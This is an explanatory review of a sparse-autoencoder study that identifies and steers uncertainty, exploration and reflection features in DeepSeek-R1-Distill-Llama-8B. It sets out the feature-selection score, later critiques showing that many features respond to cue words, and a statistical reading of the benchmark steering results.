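# Reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: the sparse-autoencoder study by Galichin et al.

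## The model, the sparse autoencoder and the score that selects features

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer. Anyone can read the trace, but reading it reveals little about the underlying computation. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), all seven affiliated with the Moscow institute AIRI, studied that computation in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They searched the model's internal numbers for single directions that correspond to recognisable parts of reasoning, and they report finding directions for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. They also report that amplifying some of these directions makes the model reason longer and answer more benchmark questions correctly, and that most of the directions appear only after reasoning training.

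The paper exists in two versions. The first went online on 24 March 2025. The authors then presented *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026) in revised form at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in Singapore on 25 January 2026, and the proceedings came out on 14 March. The abstract became more modest along the way. In 2025 it offered "the first mechanistic account" of reasoning in language models; Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) call the work a first step towards a mechanistic understanding. The features in the main results changed too. Paper Reviews by AI's *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), a machine-written review that reproduces the first version's results table, lists #15136, #17456, #46379 and #62777, and none of these appears in the matching table of 2026. (Anyone who meets one of those numbers elsewhere is probably reading about the 2025 version.)

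The paper's title comes from a sentence the model wrote while the authors were amplifying reasoning features. The model was asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Without amplification, it wrote about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and answered (3, π/2). With amplification, it wrote about 2,000 tokens, including "I think I've covered all the bases here" and a list of the checks it had made, and gave the same answer.

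### The model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in January 2025. It had used reinforcement learning to train a very large reasoning model, R1, and then trained several smaller models to imitate R1, using text that R1 had generated. This one started as Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Galichin and colleagues chose it because it could reason and because its open weights let them inspect its internal activations.

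The small model learned both how R1 reasons and how it phrases its reasoning by imitating the same text, so its use of "wait" and "maybe" is copied from R1.

Other groups had applied sparse autoencoders, the tool described below, to these models before AIRI's researchers did. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced a pair for the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and described them as the first public ones for a true reasoning model. For the 8B model, Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025) lists a set that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released in February 2025, a month before the AIRI paper. The more distinctive part of the AIRI work is its procedure for deciding which of the tool's many thousands of outputs relate to reasoning.

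### The sparse autoencoder

A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer for each token it processes. The list at one layer for one token is called an activation. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. Under a widely held hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all 4,096 numbers, and an activation is approximately a sum of a few of these patterns at different strengths.

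A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding the patterns. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a strength is either zero or positive. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together make up the SAE's dictionary. A feature is one entry in that dictionary, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Each feature has an arbitrary number, such as #61104, but no label. People must work out any meaning it has afterwards by looking at where it is active and what it does.

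Training adjusts the two matrices to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the SAE to explain each activation with as few features as possible. The penalty includes the length of each feature's direction, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first; the authors raised it from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of training and left it there.

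Galichin et al. trained the SAE on the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model. They chose this layer because earlier work found that language models hold most of their knowledge around that depth. The dictionary has 65,536 features, 16 for every dimension of the activation. The training text was 1 billion tokens, half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of R1's reasoning traces on mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

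On average, about 85 of the 65,536 features are active on a token, and the reconstruction from them explains 84.2% of the variance in the activations. Galichin and colleagues regard this as reliable reconstruction with few active features. However, about a sixth of the variance is unexplained, and if part of the model's reasoning lies there, searching the dictionary will not find it.

The activations come from running the 8B model over existing text, and R1 generated the text in the reasoning half of the data. The authors therefore found their features while the 8B model was processing another model's reasoning. They examined the 8B model's own output only later, when they amplified the features and observed how it changed.

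### The reasoning vocabulary

The sparse autoencoder has 65,536 unlabelled features, so searching them for reasoning features requires some marker of where reasoning happens. Galichin and colleagues chose words that people use when they think aloud, which are frequent in R1's traces. All the later steps of the selection depend on their hypothesis that these words mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally.

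To find the words, Galichin et al. compared R1's solutions to problems in OpenThoughts-114k with formal, step-by-step reference solutions to the same problems. They ranked words by their frequency in R1's solutions minus their frequency in the reference solutions, and kept those above the point where the curve flattens out. They then removed words that are frequent in the Google Books Ngram Corpus, which counts words across millions of digitised books, because a word that is common everywhere is a poor sign of reasoning. From the remaining words, they selected by hand those that earlier research on classroom discussion had linked to reasoning, along with some they had noticed in R1's traces.

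This left ten words, which form the reasoning vocabulary. Galichin et al. give "perhaps" (uncertainty), "however" (reflection) and "alternatively" (exploration) as examples of the kind of word they were looking for. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) mention "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, AIRI's account for a general audience.

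The subtraction may not isolate words specific to reasoning. A reference solution and an R1 trace differ in how much reasoning they show, but they also differ in register, since one is a finished write-up and the other is a monologue. A word can score high because it belongs to deliberation or merely because it belongs to informal talk, and the frequency difference doesn't distinguish the two. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), who later tested this same SAE in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, make a similar criticism of all methods that compare text with visible reasoning to text without it. The two kinds of text differ systematically in wording and style, so a feature that separates them may be detecting the wording rather than the reasoning.

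Galichin and colleagues report ablation experiments, which remove something to see what stops working, and say these confirm that the ten words play a functional role in the model's reasoning. If they are right, the model reasons worse without "wait", which is plausible because writing "wait" commits it to a second look. But that would not establish what a feature active near "wait" represents. A feature that only registered hedging words would pass the same test, provided the words themselves were useful.

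### ReasonScore

The authors rank all 65,536 features by ReasonScore, which measures how much a feature's activity concentrates around the reasoning vocabulary.

The score is a feature's share of total activity on reasoning words minus its share on all other tokens. The share on reasoning words is the feature's average strength on tokens that belong to one of the ten words, divided by the sum of these averages over all features. The share on other tokens is calculated in the same way. A feature that is much more prominent on reasoning words than elsewhere gets a high score. The authors note that a similar score already existed in work on removing concepts from image generators.

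They then replaced the single tokens with windows that also include the 2 tokens before a reasoning word and the 3 after it, a width they borrowed from methods for extracting key phrases. They argue that a feature involved in a change of mind should be active before and after the word, as well as on the word itself. Including the tokens before the word makes sense. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a related technique on the same 8B model to study whether its internal state just before "wait" carries information that shapes the reasoning that follows, and they found a small set of relevant features.

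The last ingredient is a penalty for features that respond to only a few of the ten words. For each word $r_j$, take the feature's average strength in the windows around that word, and divide by the total over all the words, so that the results $p_i(r_j)$ add up to 1. Their normalised entropy is

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|}\sum_{j} p_i(r_j)\,\log p_i(r_j)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of words. $H_i$ equals 1 when the feature is equally active around every word and 0 when it is active around one word only. The full score is

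$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = (\text{share inside windows}) \times H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; (\text{share outside windows})$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha = 0$ there is no penalty, and large values favour features that cover the whole vocabulary. Galichin et al. set $\alpha = 0.7$ as "a reasonable default".

A small example shows how this works out. Suppose the vocabulary had four words, and take a feature with a share of 0.010 inside the windows and 0.002 outside. (An inside share of 0.010 is large. With about 85 features active on each token, it is roughly what one feature would hold if it were active at average strength almost everywhere in the windows.) The score then depends on how the feature spreads its activity over the four words:

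| Activity over the four words | $H$ | $H^{0.7}$ | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all four | 1 | 1 | 0.0080 |
| 70% on one, 10% on each of the others | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.0056 |
| Equal on two, none on the others | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.0042 |
| All on one | 0 | 0 | −0.0020 |

In the third row, for instance, $H = \log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$, and $0.010 \times 0.5^{0.7} - 0.002$ is about 0.004. In the bottom row the entropy is zero, so the term containing the inside share is also zero and only the subtraction is left. With this penalty, a feature that detects only the word "wait" scores below zero, as the authors intended.

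But it does so less thoroughly than the bottom row suggests. The feature in the second row mostly detects one word, yet it keeps three quarters of its inside share. The effect is weaker still in real traces, because these words cluster. In "Wait, maybe", the word "wait" is two tokens before "maybe", which puts it inside the window for "maybe", so even a feature active only on "wait" would get some credit for "maybe".

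The top row is the more serious problem. A feature that activates on hedging words in any context gets the best score in the table, because neither the formula nor the data penalizes it. Galichin et al. computed ReasonScore on 10 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114k, where "maybe" and "wait" nearly always occur during work on a problem. Text that uses these words in other settings, such as a letter that says "maybe" about dinner plans, would distinguish a detector of reasoning from a detector of hedging, but the score is not computed on such text.

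The same choice of data also means that ReasonScore will tend to miss features for sustained deduction, as opposed to hesitating and changing course, if the model has them. Both sides of the subtraction come from the same collection of reasoning text, with tokens near the ten words on one side and the remaining tokens on the other. A feature that is active steadily through every line of a derivation would have about the same share inside the windows as outside, and its score would be zero or less. Ma and colleagues ranked the features of this SAE by how much more strongly each one activates on reasoning text than on general web text. A steadily active feature could rank high by that measure, and there is no reason to expect the two methods to pick the same candidates.

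ReasonScore also favours strongly active features over selective ones, because it uses the difference between shares rather than their ratio. Ignoring the entropy term, a feature with a share of 0.010 inside the windows and 0.005 outside scores 0.005, even though it is only twice as prominent near the reasoning words. A perfectly selective feature, with a share of 0.001 inside and zero outside, scores only 0.001.

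Galichin et al. kept the features that scored above the 0.997 quantile, the top 0.3%, which they report as 200 features. They chose this cut-off after looking at the distribution of scores. They acknowledge that the window size and $\alpha$ need further testing, and that ten words may not capture every pattern of reasoning.

### How well the score selects

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ReasonScore with another method of selecting features in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They wanted features that could steer a model into a chosen reasoning strategy, such as backtracking or checking a result by a second method. ReasonScore selects features by when they are active, whereas their method selects them by their effect on the output. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the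 next token, and kept the features that most strongly raised the scores of words typical of a strategy. This gave 143 features on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They then used ReasonScore to select the same number and counted how many features in each group could steer the model's strategy.

The proportion was 0.33 for ReasonScore and 0.61 for the rival method, each with a margin of about 0.08. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the proportions were 0.27 and 0.52.

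The gap is large, but the test conditions favored the rival method. Fang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same two datasets, but on the last layer of each model, where almost no computation remains before the next word is chosen. A method that uses a feature's direct effect on words should work best there. At layer 19, the rest of the network still has to process the feature's contribution, so the advantage might well be smaller. The test also measured control over strategies, and a feature could track something about reasoning without being a good way to control it.

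Still, a hit rate of one in three is in line with what Galichin and colleagues found when they reviewed their 200 candidates by hand. They judged 46 (23%) to be interpretable as uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

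## What activates the selected features: reasoning or its typical words

Galichin and colleagues chose the 46 features by hand from the 200 candidates. For each candidate, they collected passages from OpenThoughts-114k that activated it and displayed them next to the words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. They accepted a feature if the concept they saw in it was reliably present in the text whenever the feature was active, if the feature was active in a variety of reasoning tasks, and if its effect on the next word made sense as part of reasoning.

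The accepted features fall into three modes. Uncertainty (for example, #61104) means hesitation, doubt and provisional thinking. Exploration (#25953) means considering several possibilities or looking at the problem from another side. Reflection (#4395 and #46691) means returning to earlier steps and judging them again. The authors think some of the other 154 candidates may also contribute to reasoning, but found their activation patterns too ambiguous to classify.

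Galichin et al. also amplified and suppressed each accepted feature while the model generated text, and had GPT-4o describe how the text changed. The descriptions fell into nine groups, including self-correction, numerical validation and the handling of edge cases, with 5 of the 46 features left in a mixed class. This experiment provides evidence about how the features affect the output, but little about what activates them.

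### Why activating examples are not enough

The displays have the same weakness as ReasonScore because every passage came from a reasoning trace. In those traces, a feature for doubt and a feature for the word "maybe" would have nearly the same top examples, and both could pass the first two criteria. The third criterion doesn't separate them either, because the effect of making "wait" more likely looks like reasoning whether or not the model is reconsidering anything.

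*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that would distinguish a feature for backtracking from a feature for the cue word "wait". A cue word often accompanies reasoning but can appear without it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. The backtracking feature should be active only on the first sentence, and the cue-word feature only on the second.

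### Token injection

In their tests, Ma and colleagues call a feature genuine if it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They did not start from the 46 features. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation:

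$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features as candidates, separately for two datasets: s1K-1.1, with 1,000 hard mathematics problems and reasoning traces, and General Inquiry, with 6,000 questions from many fields. For AIRI's SAE, the candidates' average d was 0.675 on s1K-1.1 and 0.781 on General Inquiry. These separations are moderate, and lower than those for any Gemma-3 layer in the main comparison.

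For each candidate, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted a few of these into 500 web texts and compared the feature's activation with its activation on 500 texts without the insertion. A typical insertion was three tokens in a text of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them or adding whole phrases, and classed each feature by the largest effect. For AIRI's SAE, the counts per 100 candidates were:

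| Class | Effect of injection | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 23 | 41 |

(The 46 in this table has nothing to do with the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues accepted.)

A handful of tokens had at least a small effect on 77 candidates in one list and 59 in the other, and a large effect on 46 and 25, respectively. Taking the largest of eight effects raises these counts, but chance explains little of the increase. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that tokens don't affect would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 in any of the eight tries. The rule counts a feature as token-driven even if only one arrangement of its tokens activates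 it strongly. That is fair for testing whether tokens can be enough to activate a feature, but less fair for determining what usually activates it.

A bigger worry is the unit of measurement. Cohen's d compares the change with the spread among texts, and not with how active the feature is during reasoning. A feature that is nearly always at zero on web text has a tiny spread, so even a faint activation can give a large d. Ma and colleagues report absolute activations for only one layer, in Gemma-3-12B. There the average activation was 417 on plain web text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, which looks like parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection got less than halfway to the level of reasoning text. (Among the layers in the main comparison, this one also had the weakest injection effects on s1K, so others may come closer.)

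One result for AIRI's SAE is hard to explain if the features simply detect words. On General Inquiry, the median candidate had 83% of its activity on 30 tokens, against 53% on s1K, yet injection affected fewer of the General Inquiry candidates. Some of them may be active on particular words only when the surrounding text is reasoning, which would make them more than word detectors. Or the tokens that activate them most may be so common in web text that adding three more changes nothing. The published counts are consistent with either explanation.

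### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to analyze 20 context-dependent features drawn at random from each of the two lists. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, with the activation strength at each token, and proposed a hypothesis about the pattern. It then wrote five non-reasoning passages that fit the pattern and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the feature. A non-reasoning passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could repeat this for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict.

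It classified none of AIRI's features as genuine on either dataset. Its confidence was high for 19 of the 20 features on General Inquiry but only 14 of the 20 on s1K, the lowest proportion in the main results. The sample left out 21 of the 41 context-dependent features on General Inquiry. If four of the 41 were genuine, a random draw of 20 would miss them all about 6% of the time, so a few of the features left out could be genuine, but probably not many.

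The weight the verdicts deserve depends on the counterexamples, which the paper prints in full for one layer of Gemma-3-4B. Some are convincing, such as directions for tourists crossing a jungle to a ruined temple, which activated a feature that was also active on reasoning passages of the form "I first need to". Others are less convincing. Gemini classified as non-reasoning a passage in which someone plans how to critique a novel and decides what to consider first, which many people would call reasoning.

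The paraphrases can also change the reasoning itself. In one original, the writer looks at a problem about stickers and works out that they need to subtract. The paraphrase keeps the arithmetic but states impersonally that subtracting gives the answer, so it no longer shows anyone deciding what to do. This matters a great deal for uncertainty and reflection, because a paraphrase without "maybe" or "wait" can easily turn a doubtful passage into a confident one, and a genuine uncertainty feature should then be inactive. It would also help to know how often the procedure passes a feature whose meaning nobody disputes.

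### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cue features. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a direction that all reasoning passages share, such as one for "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that differs between passages, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ sets its overall size.

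They then assume a perfect dictionary, with one entry for each of these directions and all entries at right angles, and work out which strengths minimize the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The answer is simple. Every strength moves towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any strength smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied component has to pay in each of its $k-1$ directions, where its typical size is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. With enough directions, nearly all of these small pieces fall below the threshold and vanish. The theorem puts an upper bound on the share of the component's energy (its squared length) that survives on average:

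$$\text{share} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For $\lambda/b = 0.2$, the threshold is $0.1b$. The last column below uses an exact formula from the proof, and shows that the bound is generous:

| Directions ($k-1$) | Typical size in each | Bound on surviving share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.10b$ | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | $0.05b$ | 5% | 1% |
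| 900 | $0.03b$ | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue as large as the whole varied component ($a = b$) would keep a strength of $0.9b$ and 81% of its energy in every row.

The penalty in Ma and colleagues' analysis is the same kind that AIRI used, but the rest of the analysis is idealised, and they present it as motivation for their experiments. A sparse code does worst when variation is spread evenly over hundreds of directions. If real reasoning falls into recurring patterns, training can give each pattern its own feature, and a few active features would then capture much of the variation.

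The theorem doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word, either. If the model had one stable direction for uncertainty, regardless of wording, the penalty would spare it in the same way. The theorem is a reason to expect features for anything that stays constant across reasoning passages, including but not limited to words.

### How far the critique reaches the 46 features

Nobody has reported running these tests on the 46 features as a set. Ma and colleagues used AIRI's dictionary but chose their own candidates, and they do not report how many of the 46 are among them. The overlap may be small, because ReasonScore uses different data and a different formula from their selection method. In the Gemma-3 models, switching the reasoning dataset alone left only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates in common.

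The texts were also short, at 64 tokens or roughly 50 words, while the trace about polar coordinates ran to 1,500 tokens. Fifty words leave little room to make an argument and then doubt it, so features for reflection were unlikely to reach the list.

This does little to support the original claim, though. ReasonScore selects features that are active near ten cue words, so its selections are probably, if anything, more sensitive to injected tokens than features chosen without reference to any vocabulary. Reading examples by hand could not have filtered out features that merely detect words, because the examples came from reasoning traces and the readers would have needed to see the same words outside reasoning.

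The critique also does not deny that the model represents reasoning. To count as a reasoning feature under its definition, a single feature must track reasoning however it is worded. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. Feature #61104 could be one of these mixed features, in which case the label "uncertainty" would be incomplete but not baseless.

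Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have replied. Their AAAI paper does not cite the critique, which first appeared in January 2026, the month of the conference. The general-audience account by Khamadeev and Galichin predates the critique. Both the account and the AAAI paper include caveats that the team may have missed some reasoning features, but the critique asks whether they wrongly accepted some. Both groups have published their code, and Ma and colleagues needed only about an hour on one GPU to select and inject 100 features, so testing the original 46 features directly would take little compute.

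### Evidence from other autoencoders

Three later studies trained different autoencoders on different models, so they bear on the general issue and not on AIRI's features in particular.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which, like AIRI's model, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their most active feature during reasoning, F4416, is active on phrases such as "let's see" and "isn't working", but also in the middle of plain calculations. They interpret it as monitoring trial and error. When they suppressed it, the model used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", but it also wrote much less mathematical notation and put its final answer in the required box only 10% of the time. Suppressing either of the next two features also reduced the notation, and the model never boxed its answer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning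 and syntax share the same features. However, they had picked the three features with the most total activity, and removing any very active direction may simply damage the model. Suppressing F4416 made the output several times longer and more repetitive. Under either explanation, the words near a feature's peak activation did not show everything the feature did.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each step of a solution one sparse code, whereas an ordinary SAE gives one to each token. Small classifiers were then trained to predict facts about the step from the code. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, step-level codes predicted the step's length with an error of about 2 tokens, compared with about 30 for token-level codes. This is as expected, because training required a decoder to reconstruct the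 step from its step-level code. On the same problems, token-level features were slightly better at predicting whether the step was correct, with 86.9% accuracy against 86.2% for the best step-level version. Always guessing the more common answer gives 70.7%. So token-level features contain information beyond vocabulary when a classifier uses them all together, which fits the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

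Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of dependence on cue words. They trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, some on activations at individual tokens and some on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They picked the feature in each SAE that best detected backtracking, then tested that same feature on passages that still described backtracking but no longer contained words such as "wait". The best features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5% of these passages, while the best feature from an SAE trained to reconstruct the averages detected 66%. An average contains only information that is already in the individual activations, so the token-level features mostly missed information about backtracking that was there. But Qwen3.5-9B-Base is a base model, and Wang and colleagues trained the SAEs on general text. AIRI's SAE, whose training included half a billion tokens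 of reasoning traces, might do better.

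## What steering the features does to reasoning length and accuracy

Galichin and colleagues also tested the features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. At layer 19, they replaced each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, W_{\text{dec},i}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}$ is the feature's direction, and $f_i^{\max}$ is its highest activation on a sample of OpenThoughts-114k. The steering strength $\gamma$ scales the addition. At $\gamma = 2$, steering adds the feature at twice that maximum to whatever was already there, and a negative $\gamma$ pushes the activation the opposite way. The addition doesn't depend on the context, so it is the same when the model is comparing two approaches as when it is copying out a fraction, where the feature would normally be inactive.

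To choose the strength $\gamma$, Galichin et al. steered 10 of the features on MATH-500 at strengths from 1 to 8. Strengths between 1 and 3 influenced the output without badly damaging it, so the researchers used $\gamma = 2$ in all the benchmark runs.

GPT-4o described text steered at a wider range of strengths, from −4 to 4, including some that Galichin and colleagues later avoided. They conclude from the groups these descriptions fell into that the features are causally linked to reasoning. But some of the groups, such as "Structural and Logical Organization" and "Semantic Elaboration, Conceptual Depth", are so broad that they could describe an edit to almost any essay. A judge that has to describe an effect will also usually find one. Descriptions for randomly chosen features would show how often GPT-4o finds reasoning in any steered output, but the AAAI paper gives none.

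### The benchmark results

Galichin et al. first steered each of the 46 features on MATH-500 and measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer. Nine features raised it by at least 0.5 points, 29 left it about the same or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. So for 37 of the 46 features, amplification brought no gain of even half a point. (In March 2025, Galichin and colleagues had written that steering "systematically enhances reasoning performance". The 2026 abstract drops the adverb.)

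They took the nine best features and added #3942, which made responses much shorter at little cost in accuracy. They ran these ten on three benchmarks: AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition; MATH-500; and GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. The accuracy measure was now maj@4, for which the model answers four times and the most common answer counts. The paper's table covers seven of the ten features. Lengths are average reasoning tokens, in thousands:

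| Feature | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Length, AIME | Length, MATH | Length, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| #61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| #16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| #25953 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| #4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| #46691 | 56.7 | 94.2 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
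| #16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| #3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

The abstract reports a 2.2% gain in performance and reasoning traces that are 20.5% longer. Both numbers are for MATH-500, but they come from steering different features. Steering #4395 produced the accuracy gain and lengthened the traces by only 5%. The 20.5% increase in length came from steering #16778, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The introduction gives the best accuracy gain and the largest increase in length for each of the three benchmarks, and the two always come from different features.

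Khamadeev and Galichin told a general audience that strengthening the features made reasoning 13–20% longer. That is almost exactly the range for feature #16778 alone, 13.7% to 20.5%. Five features in the table lengthened reasoning on every benchmark, by an average of 12% on AIME, 9% on MATH-500 and 6% on GPQA.

The same five are the only features in the table that improved both accuracy and length on all three benchmarks. Galichin and colleagues count seven of the ten, which would be right only if two of the three features missing from the table also did.

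Steering feature #61104 produced the largest accuracy gain in the table, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, and its traces were 3% to 8% shorter than the baseline on all three benchmarks. Feature #16778 added the most length on average but had the smallest accuracy gains of the six features that improved accuracy on every benchmark. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the accuracy gains.

Steering feature #3942 shortened the traces by 10% to 15%. The paper's text gives 7.7%, which doesn't match the table; 7.7% is the figure for #61104 on MATH-500. With #3942 steered, the model solved one fewer problem on MATH-500 and answered seven fewer questions correctly on GPQA, but solved one more problem on AIME.

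### Noise and selection

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain of 13.4 points means that the steered model solved 20 problems instead of 16. Both models faced the same problems, and only those that one solved and the other missed help to compare them. If steering did nothing, each of these would be equally likely to favour either model. In the best case for steering, it fixed four problems and broke none. Four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight, so a difference this large could easily be chance. The evidence would be weaker if steering fixed five problems and broke one. Feature #61104 was also the best of ten features, and picking the best of ten makes a large gain by chance more likely.

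On MATH-500, steering feature #4395 raised the number of problems solved from 466 to 477. By the same reasoning, this gain passes the usual 5% threshold as long as the steered model failed no more than seven of the problems the baseline had solved. But Galichin et al. had already used MATH-500 to choose the steering strength and the features. Even if they generated fresh answers for the final run, they had selected features that suit these 500 problems.

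The screening was also lenient, since a gain of 0.5 points is only three problems out of 500. If steering had no effect and chance alone moved each score by about three problems (one standard deviation), about nine of the 46 features would still pass, and nine did. Chance on that scale would not explain the eight features that lowered accuracy by more than 2 points, so steering clearly affects accuracy, but the screening is stronger evidence that it can hurt accuracy than that it can improve it.

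AIME and GPQA were not used to select the features, so they are the fairer tests. Steering six of the seven features raised GPQA accuracy by 1 to 4 points, and steering each of the seven raised AIME accuracy. This is somewhat encouraging, but every result is compared with the same baseline, and a slightly unlucky baseline run would make every feature look helpful. Four of the seven AIME gains amount to one extra problem each, and #3942 raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on the other two benchmarks. Running the unsteered model several more times would take little compute and would help show whether the baseline was unusually low.

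The increases in length are better supported, at least for #16778. The MATH-500 average covers about 2,000 traces, four for each of 500 problems. If the standard deviation of their lengths is about equal to the average length, the standard error is around 90 tokens, well below the 800 tokens that #16778 added. The other increases on MATH-500 are less certain because they are only 200 or 300 tokens and the table rounds to the nearest hundred.

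The AAAI paper has no error bars and no comparison with random directions of the same size. The missing comparison matters especially for length, because disturbing the model can lengthen a trace without adding any reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed a very active feature in a sibling model, the output became several times longer and more repetitive. Accuracy held up in the AAAI paper, so the disruption was less severe, but some of the extra tokens could still come from disturbing the model, largely regardless of the direction used.

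### Trials on other models

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering trial with the same formula and strength, $\gamma = 2$, on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Google. They steered the three features at layer 22 that best separated reasoning text from web text. Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 and 37.9% on GPQA Diamond. Steering the three features gave AIME scores of 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and GPQA scores of 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively.

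Ma and colleagues describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates how far accuracy fell. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the text became incoherent or reached the 16,384-token limit. The most likely explanation is that the steering was too strong for this model. Ma and colleagues tried only one strength, whereas Galichin and colleagues had searched for one that worked on their own model.

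The trial provides little evidence about AIRI's features because it used a different model, autoencoder and selection method. Ma and colleagues used AIRI's SAE in their token-injection tests but report no steering with it. Their trial does show that a feature can separate reasoning text from other text without improving reasoning when amplified.

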